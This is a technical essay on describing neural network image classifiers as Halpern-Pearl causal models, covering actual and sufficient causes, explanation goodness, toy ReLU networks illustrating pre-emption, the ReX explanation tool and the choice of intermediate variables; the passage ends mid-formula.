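# Extracting causal models from neural network classifiers

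## Causal models and how a classifier can be described as one

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "no tumour". Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer below into one new number. A training procedure uses labelled examples to set the weights in these combinations, so no engineer decides what a given neuron computes. This makes it hard to say why a network gave an image a particular label.

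One way to explain a classifier's label is to describe the classifier as a causal model and ask which facts about the image caused the label. The simplest model contains only the pixels and the label. Extracting a deeper one means finding variables inside the trained network that lie between the pixels and the label, such as whether the image shows an ear, and working out how they depend on the pixels and on one another. The vocabulary comes from a theory of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which is based on equations between variables.

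### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model describes a situation using variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and equations inside the model determine the values of the endogenous variables. Formally, a model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the possible values of each. F contains one function for each endogenous variable X, which determines the value of X from the values of the other variables. A context is a setting u of the exogenous variables.

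The equations have a direction. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, then X gets its value from U and Y, but it does not follow that Y gets its value from X − U.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a forest fire as an example. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. A single exogenous variable determines both L and MD. In the conjunctive version, the fire needs both lightning and the match, so FF = min(L, MD). In the disjunctive version, either is enough, so FF = max(L, MD).

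The graph of a model has a node for each variable. It has an arrow from X to Y if changing X can change Y when all other variables are held fixed at some setting. Here the arrows run from the exogenous variable to L and MD, and from those two to FF. If the graph has no loops, one can solve the equations in order, so the context determines every other value. None of the models discussed below has loops in its graph.

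An intervention sets a variable X to a chosen value x by replacing the equation for X with X = x, leaving the other equations unchanged, and solving again. In the context where lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, setting L to 0 saves the forest in the conjunctive model, but the forest still burns in the disjunctive model. An intervention changes nothing upstream of it, so if one sets FF to 0, the lightning still strikes. Intervening therefore differs from observing, since a person who observed an unburnt forest in the disjunctive model could infer that there had been no lightning.

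### Causes and explanations

Lawyers often test for causes by asking whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. In the conjunctive fire, both the lightning and the match pass this test. In the disjunctive fire, neither passes, because the other would have burnt the forest anyway, but something still caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore relaxed the test in their definitions, which allow some other variables to be held fixed while the candidate cause is changed. The difficulty has been deciding which variables to hold fixed, and at which values.

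In the version that Halpern proposed in 2015, now the usual one in work on classifiers, one may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Write (M, u) ⊨ φ for "φ is true in model M and context u", and [X ← x]φ for "φ would be true if X were set to x". X may be several variables at once. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
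- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing X, with W frozen as it was, prevents the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no strict subset of X would do.

In the disjunctive forest-fire example, this makes the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 the actual cause, since both variables must change for the forest to survive. The lightning (L = 1) is only part of that cause.

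An example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Brad Weslake shows why the restriction to actual values is useful. Three switches each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights if at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1, B and C are at −1, and the lamp is on. A seems to have nothing to do with this. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions counted A as a cause because they allowed one to imagine B moved to 1, where A's position would matter, but the 2015 definition does not count it as one. Halpern concedes that no argument can show that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

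Freezing W makes a difference only if W contains a variable that the candidate cause affects, because any other variable would have kept its value anyway. The clause therefore has little effect in a model without intermediate variables, and adding them can change what counts as a cause.

A cause identifies what would have had to be different, but an explanation should usually also identify what was enough to bring about the outcome. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies Halpern's notion of a sufficient cause, which has four conditions. SC1 is the same as AC1. SC2 requires that some conjunct of X = x be part of an actual cause of φ, possibly together with facts outside X. SC3 requires that setting X to x bring about φ in every context u′, written (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ. SC4 again requires that X be minimal.

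Chockler and Halpern use the example of a dry forest with three arsonists. ML1, ML2 and ML3 record whether each arsonist drops a match, and FB records whether the forest burns. In context u1, one match is enough to burn the forest, and arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one. In u2, one match is enough and all three drop one. In u3, two matches are needed, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them. The pair ML1 = 1 ∧ ML2 = 1 is an actual cause of the fire in u1, because the forest survives only if neither match is dropped. In u2, the actual cause is all three matches, so the pair meets SC2 when combined with the third match. In u3, the pair fails SC1 because arsonist 2 doesn't drop a match. The pair satisfies SC3 because matches from arsonists 1 and 2 would burn the forest in any of the three contexts. Chockler and Halpern conclude that the pair is a sufficient cause in u1 and u2.

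Strictly, the example needs a fourth context. The forest burns in the first three anyway, so ML1 = 1 alone satisfies SC1 to SC3 in u1 and u2, and the pair is not minimal. Adding a context u4, in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any, fixes this because a match from arsonist 1 alone does nothing there, while matches from arsonists 1 and 2 together start the fire.

An explanation is relative to a set K of contexts, the ones that the person asking treats as possible. X = x explains φ relative to K if it meets these conditions:

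- **EX1.** In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ; and in every context in K, setting X to x brings about φ.
- **EX2.** X is minimal.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

Few real cases meet EX1 without exception, so Halpern's theory also has partial explanations, graded by a pair of probabilities over contexts:

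α ≤ Pr(some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ | X = x and φ)

β ≤ Pr([X ← x]φ)

The pair (α, β) is the goodness of the explanation. Roughly, α measures how often the stated facts are part of a cause when they and the outcome are both present, and β measures how often they are enough to produce the outcome. If the four arson contexts are equally likely, ML1 = 1 alone has goodness (1, 3/4), because arsonist 1's match is part of a cause whenever it falls and the forest burns, but in u4 it would not have been enough to start the fire. The two matches together have goodness (1, 1).

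### Three causal models of one classifier

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) applied this framework to machine learning classifiers, and Chockler and Halpern used it for images. In Chockler and Halpern's model, each pixel i has a variable Vᵢ for its colour and intensity, and a variable O holds the label. The context determines the pixel values, which in turn determine O, and the equation for O is the entire neural network. They describe this graph as having depth two. Mothilal and colleagues note that the network's layers could serve as intermediate nodes, but their definitions use only the features and the output.

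Contexts in this model amount to images, so α and β describe collections of images. Suppose the label is "cat" and the proposed explanation is the set of pixels that show the cat's head. β measures what fraction of images would get the label "cat" with this head pasted on top. A tiny head would rarely change the label, so β would be small. A nonzero α requires images in which the label depends on the head, such as those where the rest of the cat is out of view. If K contains only pictures of whole cats, and the body is enough for the label, α can be zero even though the head looks like a good explanation to a person.

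The choice of probabilities matters just as much for rare labels. Chockler and Halpern point out that nearly every brain scan from the general population gets the label "no tumour", so a single unremarkable pixel can score high on both measures. They address this by taking the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring α and β to be very close to 1.

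Halpern's definition and that of Mothilal and colleagues also differ in which cases α counts. Mothilal and colleagues use a toy classifier with three binary features that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the explanation x₂ = 1 has a β of 1/2. Its α is 1 under Halpern's definition, because when x₃ is also 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 together form a cause. When Mothilal and colleagues apply the measure to counterfactual explanations, they count only cases where changing the stated feature alone flips the output, so α falls to 1/2.

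A cat picture may contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the label, such as the ears and nose in one set and the tail and hind paws in another. Under Halpern's definition, each set is an explanation. Mothilal and colleagues use a stricter requirement, that the explanation itself contain a whole cause, so only all the sets together qualify. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable, and their objection seems right because most people would accept the ears and nose as an explanation.

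*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool based on a variant of the depth-two model. Each pixel variable is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if the tool has masked it, and O is 1 if the label stays the same as for the full image. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when everything else is masked. ReX approximates such sets by running the classifier on masked images, without access to its internals. The sets cover 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the depth-two model to find a small change to a brain scan that would turn a mistaken "no tumour" into "tumour".

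At the other extreme, every neuron can be a variable. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that any feedforward network, meaning one whose numbers flow from input to output without loops, corresponds to a causal model of this kind, in which each neuron's equation is the arithmetic it performs. They also show how to reduce this model to the simple depth-two one. If the label depends on two hidden neurons, y = g(h₁, h₂), and these depend on the input, h₁ = f₁(x) and h₂ = f₂(x), then substitution gives y = g(f₁(x), f₂(x)). Repeating this layer by layer removes every hidden neuron. Inputs then affect the output only directly, as *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Two networks that give every input the same label therefore share one depth-two model, even if their interiors are quite different.

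The neuron-level model is exact, which is unusual for a causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of computation inside language models, contrasts this with causal analysis in most other fields. An epidemiologist has to infer the causal graph from data and can intervene only rarely. Researchers studying a network already have the graph and every equation, can intervene as often as they like, and can read all the values at once. But the network has an enormous number of variables and parameters, and apart from the inputs and outputs, most have no obvious meaning.

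Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) conclude in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that saying a certain neuron caused a network to report a pedestrian may be true but is no use to the person who asked. That person wants to know whether the head in the picture mattered, and a model whose only variables are neurons cannot express that question.

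They also argue that the individual neuron may not be a natural unit. One can insert two extra linear layers into a network, with weight matrices that are inverses of each other. The second layer undoes the first, so the output never changes. But the neuron-level model now has different variables in the middle, which can be almost any linear mixture of the original activations (the values that the neurons take on a given input).

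Some models fall between the two extremes, with variables coarser than neurons but finer than the whole network. *The Hydra Effect* uses entire layers as variables, and acknowledges that these are probably too coarse to capture everything relevant. Harradon and colleagues propose using concepts. A function takes the activations of all the neurons and returns the values of a smaller set of variables, which might be simple groups of neurons or might represent heads, arms and legs. In such a model, pixels affect concepts and concepts affect the label, so a person can ask what would happen to "pedestrian" if "head" were absent.

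Harradon and colleagues want this function to satisfy two conditions. The concept model should give the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs as the neuron-level model, and it should predict the same effects of interventions on the input. Neither condition covers interventions on a concept, so a model could satisfy both and still be wrong about what the network would do if the "head" variable changed while the pixels stayed the same. Causal abstraction, a stricter relation between detailed and simple models, covers that case.

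### Structure in the network and structure in the world

The variables of a classifier are easily confused with features of the images it classifies. In a photograph of a cat, an ear makes it likely that there is an eye just below. This is a fact about cats, and so about images of cats, that would hold even if nobody had ever trained a classifier. It leaves open whether a given network computes anything that corresponds to an ear or an eye. *The Hydra Effect* explicitly states that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of its training data.

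Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate variables for the properties of an object in the world and the numbers that go into the algorithm. Their values ordinarily agree, but an intervention on the input changes a number and leaves the object alone. One can therefore study such an intervention knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without knowing anything about causes in the world.

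They show what goes wrong otherwise with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which takes two bits and ignores the second. Suppose the bits are always equal in the data, and each value occurs half the time. The average output is 1 among cases with x₂ = 1 but 1/2 overall, so an analyst who compares these averages will credit the second bit with the difference. If the analyst instead sets x₂ to 1 while x₁ varies as usual, the average stays at 1/2, and the second bit correctly gets no credit. When Shapley values, a common way to divide credit among features, are computed from the faulty comparison, the irrelevant bit gets a score of 1/4 when both bits are 1.

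The depth-two model contains no arrows between pixels, and there is some disagreement about how much of an idealisation this is. Chockler and Halpern call it a "non-trivial assumption" that in general does not hold in practice, and give the cat's ear and eye as an example. In an earlier version of their paper, they stated the independence of pixels without comment. They adopt the assumption because it greatly simplifies the search for explanations, as one of their theorems shows. The theorem assumes that no pixel affects another, that every combination of pixel values occurs in some context, that the label depends only on pixels, and that some setting of the pixels would change the label. Then SC2, the requirement about actual causes, follows from the other three conditions, so the search only has to find minimal sets of pixels that suffice. The result has no obvious counterpart for partial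 explanations.

Without independence, the shortcut can fail. In another of their examples, A copies B, and C is 1 if A or B is 1. When all three are 1, setting A to 1 is always enough for C = 1, and A = 1 is minimal. But A = 1 is not part of any actual cause, because B = 1 is already an actual cause by itself.

In two papers, Hana Chockler and colleagues argue that treating pixels as independent describes images accurately, because a classifier works on data and masking some pixels does not change the others. Their evidence includes photographs partly covered by patches of random colour. Each is a valid input, and the uncovered part is unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of a paintbrush, which can recolour one part of a picture without changing the parts around it. They attribute the resemblance between neighbouring pixels to a common cause outside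 the image.

Both positions seem right about their own subject. The numbers in the array that enters the network are independent of one another, although the visible features of a cat are not. The question of how the network computes its label concerns the array, but many interventions that treat its numbers as independent will produce pictures that no camera would take.

Some questions require a causal model that includes dependencies between the inputs. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, consider a bank whose network scores the risk that a loan applicant will default. High income tends to raise expenses, and high expenses without high income lead to negative cashflow. They write these dependencies down as a causal model of the applicant and feed its variables to the network. For one applicant with high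 income and high expenses, setting income to low also lowers expenses, and the network receives both changes. If the features were independent, only income would change. The added arrows all run between inputs, so they add causal steps before the network but none inside it.

In a case study on a US food assistance programme, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes their method reported, and that 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious. They judged which causes were spurious using their model of the applicants, which they assume to be correct.

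## What intermediate variables add to an explanation

To extract a deeper model, someone has to look inside the network, choose variables and test them. Only some questions about a classifier justify that work. Two very small networks illustrate why it can matter, because they give identical labels that can have different causes.

### Two networks with the same labels

Networks A and B each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and pass them to two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂. The neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for all others.

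- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

Each network gives the label 1 if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5, and the label 0 otherwise.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁, h₂ in A | h₁, h₂ in B | Label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both networks have the same depth-two model, in which the label is 1 if at least one input is 1. The input (1, 1) has the same structure as the disjunctive forest fire example. Changing only one input leaves the label at 1, so the actual cause is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together.

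Adding h₁ and h₂ to the model of network A makes x₁ = 1 a cause by itself. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers h₁ from 1 to 0 but also raises h₂ from 0 to 1, which keeps the label at 1. Halpern's definition allows us to hold h₂ at its actual value, 0. The sum is then 0 and the label changes. The pair is no longer minimal, so it is no longer a cause. The input x₂ = 1 is not part of any cause, because the label can change only if h₁ falls, which requires changing x₁ or h₁, and changing either one is already enough.

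In network B, setting x₁ to 0 lowers h₁ but leaves h₂ at 1, because h₂ does not depend on x₁. Freezing h₂ therefore makes no difference, and the joint verdict does not change.

The difference also affects the goodness of an explanation. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely and the proposed explanation of label 1 is x₂ = 1. In the depth-two model, its goodness is (1, 1). In the deeper model of network A, β stays at 1 but α falls to 1/2, because x₂ = 1 is part of a cause on the input (0, 1) but not on (1, 1). For any explanation in terms of inputs, adding hidden variables to the model can change α but not β, because β depends only on the label that results from setting those inputs, and the added variables do not alter that label.

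Trying more inputs can distinguish some such networks but not others. If fractions are allowed, the input (0.4, 0.4) distinguishes A from B, since it gives a sum of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. But this approach fails for A and its mirror image, a network with h₁ = ReLU(x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When neither input is negative, the sum in both networks equals the larger input, so their labels always agree. Yet on (1, 1), only x₁ causes the label in A, while only x₂ causes it in the mirror image.

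The verdict on A calls for caution for two reasons. First, it relies on a state that no input produces, with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 0. A researcher can create this state by overwriting the neuron, but it is unclear how much it reveals about the network's normal operation. Second, the verdict depends on which variables the model contains. If the model includes h₁ but not h₂, there is nothing useful to freeze, and the two inputs are again a cause only jointly.

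### Suzy, Billy and pre-emption

Network A has the same structure as a story that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not, although either throw alone would have shattered it. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

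The usual model has variables for the throws (ST and BT), for the hits (SH and BH) and for the bottle shattering (BS):

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The middle equation means that Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. Chockler and Halpern's paper misprints it as BH = BT ∧ ¬BH, which would make Billy's hit depend on itself. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle does not shatter when ST is set to 0 and BH is held at its actual value, 0. The paper mistakenly writes BT instead of BH here too, but Billy did throw, so the actual value of BT is 1. Across the four combinations of throwing and not throwing, ST = 1 explains the shattering with goodness (1, 1).

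*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), which presents an algorithm for listing every actual cause in a model without loops, reaches the same conclusion, identifying Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as the two causes.

In network A, x₁ represents Suzy's throw, x₂ represents Billy's throw, and h₁ and h₂ represent their respective hits. The match is imperfect because h₂ depends directly on x₁ rather than on h₁, but this does not change which inputs count as causes. Network B corresponds to a different story, in which both rocks hit the bottle. A model that contains only the throws and the bottle cannot distinguish the two stories.

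Chockler and Halpern also adapt the story to images. Two pixels each have a power supply, but when the first pixel lights up, it switches the second one off. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. With both supplies on, the first pixel pre-empts the second. Existing explanation tools would give the first pixel as the explanation, but only because the second is dark in the input image; they do not use the link between the two. Here the pre-emption happens between the pixels, before the classifier runs, whereas in network A it happens inside the classifier.

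### What independent features simplify

The shallow model is convenient because, by Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1, one need only look for minimal sufficient sets when pixels are independent. To prove this, suppose that a set of pixels X is sufficient for the label in every context, and that some other image would get a different label. Among the images with a different label, take one that differs from the actual image in the fewest pixels, and call those pixels Y.

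Y must share a pixel with X. Otherwise the altered image would still contain all of X, and X would still produce the old label. Y is also an actual cause, because changing all of Y changes the label and changing only part of it does not, even if other pixels are held fixed. Holding them fixed makes no difference because the pixels are independent and would have kept their values anyway. So at least one pixel in X belongs to an actual cause, as the definition of a sufficient cause requires.

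This fails in the deeper model of network A. On the input (1, 1), x₂ = 1 is sufficient for label 1 in every context and is minimal, yet it belongs to no actual cause. The theorem requires a set of independent variables that includes everything on which the label directly depends. In the deeper model, the label depends directly on h₁ and h₂. A set containing only the inputs omits h₁ and h₂, and if they are added, the variables are no longer independent. The deeper model of network B violates the same condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the conclusion there either, but the conclusion still holds.

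Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier that shows why the theorem does not carry over to partial explanations. Its images have 2n + 1 pixels. An image gets label 0 if an even number of the pixels other than the first are 0, except that when none of them is 0, the first pixel must be 0 as well. If the probability of an even number is 0.9, then setting the first pixel to 0 produces label 0 with probability 0.9. But the first pixel is part of a cause only when all the others are 1. With ten other pixels, and all patterns with an even number of 0s equally likely, that happens in one of the 512 cases where the first pixel and the label are both 0. Chockler and Halpern concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that a high β does not guarantee a high α.

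The simplification also saves computing time. Chockler and colleagues note that in binary models with dependencies, deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In their depth-two model of masked pixels, one run of the classifier is enough to check whether a single pixel is an explanation. Checking a larger set is still intractable in the worst case because it requires ruling out all the smaller subsets, so practical tools approximate.

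### Questions that need a deeper model

A depth-two model can show which inputs would have to change to alter the label and which are enough to produce it, but not the route by which an input acted. In network A, x₁ raises the sum through h₁ and also suppresses h₂, but the depth-two model shows only the net result. Nor can it show whether one piece of evidence pre-empted another or both contributed.

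The possibility of pre-emption matters because images often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched for non-overlapping sets of pixels that each preserve the label when everything else is masked. With ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, they found at least two such sets in about 91 per cent of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. When they also required each set to reach 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence, the figure was 48 per cent. In such pictures the network might combine the evidence, as B does, or one part might suppress the response to another, as in A, and the pixel sets alone are not enough to tell which.

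The method also found an error. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the explanations contained part of the racket. A third contained only part of the player's shorts, and the classifier's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of racket (about 0.23). Nobody would have noticed this problem from the output alone, and the method found it without examining the network's internals.

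Pixel explanations may not be enough to repair the network, because they are compatible with two different internal structures. The network might contain a single variable for tennis scenes, which both rackets and shorts activate, or it might contain a separate route from white cloth to the label. Removing the separate route could leave the recognition of rackets intact, while removing a shared tennis variable might damage it.

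Networks A and B give an example of this problem that can be checked by hand. Suppose the correct label for (1, 1) is 0, so that the networks should respond only when exactly one input is active. Both networks then mislabel (1, 1). In A, the error comes from h₁, which responds to x₁ even when x₂ is active. Changing it to h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) corrects the label on (1, 1) and leaves the other three labels unchanged. The same edit doesn't correct the label in B, because h₂ still equals 1 on (1, 1), so B also needs h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). An engineer with only the depth-two model would not know which repair to make.

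### The case for staying shallow

Many users do not need to know about a network's intermediate variables. A doctor who wants to see which part of a scan was enough for a diagnosis needs an explanation in terms of pixels. Companies that sell medical classifiers also often keep the networks secret, so users may be unable to inspect the intermediate variables. ReX, the tool by Chockler and colleagues, still works in such cases.

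ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on combinations of them, with the rest masked. Each rectangle's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest combination that includes it and preserves the label, so a rectangle that preserves the label by itself scores 1, and one that needs one other scores 1/2. ReX then subdivides promising rectangles in the same way until the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or all four score the same. It repeats this from 20 random starting partitions and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image, highest score first, until the classifier outputs the original label again.

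Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers and four collections of images. Some, like ReX, are black-box methods, which use only the classifier's outputs. White-box methods such as Grad-CAM and LRP use the classifier's internal layers. Methods in between, such as Integrated Gradients, use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The table gives the average size of an explanation on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, and ViT is a transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

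| Tool | Access to the classifier | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | outputs | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| LIME | outputs | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | outputs | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LRP | internal layers | 27.5 | not run | not run |

ReX gave the smallest explanations in every column. The usual figure of 3 to 5 per cent of the image applies only to the two convolutional networks; on ViT, the average ranged from 14 to 22 per cent across the four collections.

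Comparing explanation sizes somewhat favours ReX, because it is the only one of the nine tools designed to find minimal sufficient sets. The others produce heat maps, from which Chockler and colleagues extracted explanations using ReX's own final step. Results on other measures were more mixed. In photographs partly covered by an irrelevant patch, 97 per cent of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patch, against 85 per cent for Grad-CAM. On one collection with human-drawn outlines of the main object, 64 per cent of ReX's explanation fell inside the outline, twice Grad-CAM's share, but on another Grad-CAM led by 67 per cent to 62. On ViT, LIME did better than ReX in all four collections at ranking pixels so that confidence rises quickly as they are added.

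ReX also did much worse than the gradient methods on the deletion test, which gives a ranking a high score if confidence falls quickly as the top pixels are removed. Chockler and colleagues reject this test as a measure of quality. In their example, a starfish picture has four separate regions that are each enough for the label, so confidence stays high until all four are removed. This is a good objection, and it again shows how often images contain spare evidence.

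Speed is not a strong reason to use the network's internal variables either. Including the extraction step, ReX took about six seconds per image and Grad-CAM about four.

These results show that a black-box method can match or beat several white-box methods at finding small sets of sufficient pixels. They leave open whether the network's interior could add to an explanation, because Grad-CAM and LRP use internal layers to score pixels and don't produce a model with intermediate variables. The shallow model is the better choice for a user who wants to know where the evidence is in the picture. It takes less work to produce, works on proprietary networks that outsiders can't inspect, and doesn't require anyone to justify a choice of hidden variables.

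### Causal structure among the inputs

A causal model can also have intermediate variables that come before the network, as in the loan and food-assistance models of Strobel and colleagues. These variables affect the verdicts in much the same way as the hidden neurons in network A do.

Suppose a network rates a loan applicant as high risk, and the applicant has high expenses and unsecured debt but not a high income. If the model treats its five features as independent, no single feature is a cause, but three pairs are: income with expenses, income with unsecured debt, and expenses with unsecured debt. Once the model includes the arrows between features, income alone is a cause. Given this applicant's background factors, a high income would come with low expenses, so changing income changes both features and flips the rating. Expenses and unsecured debt together remain a second cause, provided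 that one holds cashflow at its actual value.

Strobel and colleagues measured the effect of treating inputs as independent, using randomly generated causal models and networks trained on data from them. It produced 59 per cent more causes, which were 20 per cent larger on average, and recovered only a third of the true ones. About 74 per cent of the reported causes did change the output but included more changes than necessary. A smaller change would have been enough because it would have spread to the other features. Only 5 per cent were spurious, compared with 14.9 per cent in the food-assistance study.

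The figure from the food-assistance study is based on limited evidence. The network predicts which households' benefit decisions contain an error. It was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. Ten of the 20 features are computed from the other ten by rules in the regulations, so dependence was unusually strong. Some of the causes include a computed feature such as "eligible", which a caseworker could change only by changing the facts it is computed from.

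This approach suits tables of facts about people better than photographs, because an analyst may know how the features in a table affect one another. Arrows between inputs show how a change in the applicant's circumstances would affect the network's inputs, while hidden variables show what the network does with those inputs. A model could include both kinds of depth.

Intermediate variables of either kind make causes harder to find. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or free to respond, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n variables, or about 3.5 billion for 20. Strobel and colleagues check combinations in groups. For each candidate cause, they compute bounds on the network's output over a group. If the bounds show that the outcome holds throughout the group, they discard the group. If the outcome fails throughout, they accept the candidate. Otherwise they split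 the group and check each part.

With a limit of three minutes per case, this method found every cause in all test cases with up to 28 variables, but in none with 34. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses a heuristic search that explores only the most promising candidates and may miss some causes. It was faster with up to ten variables but ran out of time in every case with 16 or more. In tests with ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons barely changed the running time of Strobel and colleagues' method, because the neurons were not variables in the causal model. If they had been, an exact search would have been infeasible. An extracted model can therefore have a few dozen variables at most if it is to allow an exact search.

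## Choosing the intermediate variables

Even a small image classifier has thousands of neurons, and any group or mixture of them could serve as an intermediate variable. A good set of variables for a causal model meets four requirements:

- The set is small. An exact search for causes can handle a few dozen variables at most, and a person cannot inspect many more.
- Each variable has a name that tells a person what it stands for.
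- The variables are jointly sufficient for the label. If the later layers receive only the information in these variables, the network still gives the same label.
- A researcher can set each variable without putting the network into a state that no input could cause.

Harradon and colleagues ask for much the same properties and explain why the last one matters. The activations in a layer are correlated in complex ways, so overwriting one of them can break those correlations and produce misleading output. The previous section's causal conclusion about network A, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), relied on a state that no input produces.

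### Neurons, filters and layers

The simplest candidate is the activation of a single neuron, which researchers can set by overwriting it, often with 0. In a convolutional network, the usual unit is a filter, which produces a map of values across the image. Researchers can average this map into a single number or set the whole map to 0. Using neurons or filters as variables requires no further training, and their equations are already known.

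When individual neurons fail as intermediate variables, it is usually because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a small study of an aircraft classifier, summarises the common explanation, called superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features and no single name fits it.

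A whole layer can also be a variable, with all its activations as its value. If all information passes through that layer, its value is sufficient to determine the label. One can set the variable safely by copying in the activations from another input, since the network actually produced them for that input. But a layer has no useful name, so knowing that layer 9 affected the label does not explain what it contributed.

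Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested layers as units in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name that matches it best. They split part of the final layer's computation into contributions from the model's 12 layers. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, while keeping only the four largest gave 80.6. They conclude that a few layers dominate, but the evidence comes mainly from ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy only from 61.3 to 59.7 per cent, and keeping only the four largest gave 60.0.

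### Why the choice of coordinates is arbitrary

Harradon and colleagues' argument about inserted layers applies to any causal model that uses neurons as its variables. If the first inserted layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix M and the second undoes this by multiplying by M⁻¹, the variables between them are Mh.

In network A, one choice of M gives the sum and the difference of the hidden neurons:

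s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂

The inverse recovers h₁ = (s + d)/2 and h₂ = (s − d)/2, so every label stays the same. The label is 1 when s exceeds 0.5, and d has no effect on it.

This change of variables also changes the causes. With h₁ and h₂ in the model, x₁ = 1 alone causes the label on the input (1, 1), because one can hold h₂ at 0 while changing x₁. With s and d instead, setting x₁ to 0 leaves s at 1, and holding d fixed makes no difference. The label changes only if both inputs change, so they cause it only jointly, as in the depth-two model. Both models describe the same computation exactly, so anyone who claims that one input pre-empted another needs to justify their choice of intermediate variables.

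One reason to favour the neurons in network A is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the numbers before this step and unmixing them afterwards would generally change the output. The argument from mixing and unmixing applies fully only where the operations are linear, such as in the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each block adds its output.

### Directions and labelled concepts

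If coordinates are arbitrary, a variable can be any direction in activation space. For a vector v of length 1, the value of the variable is the dot product v·h. To set it to c, one replaces h with

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

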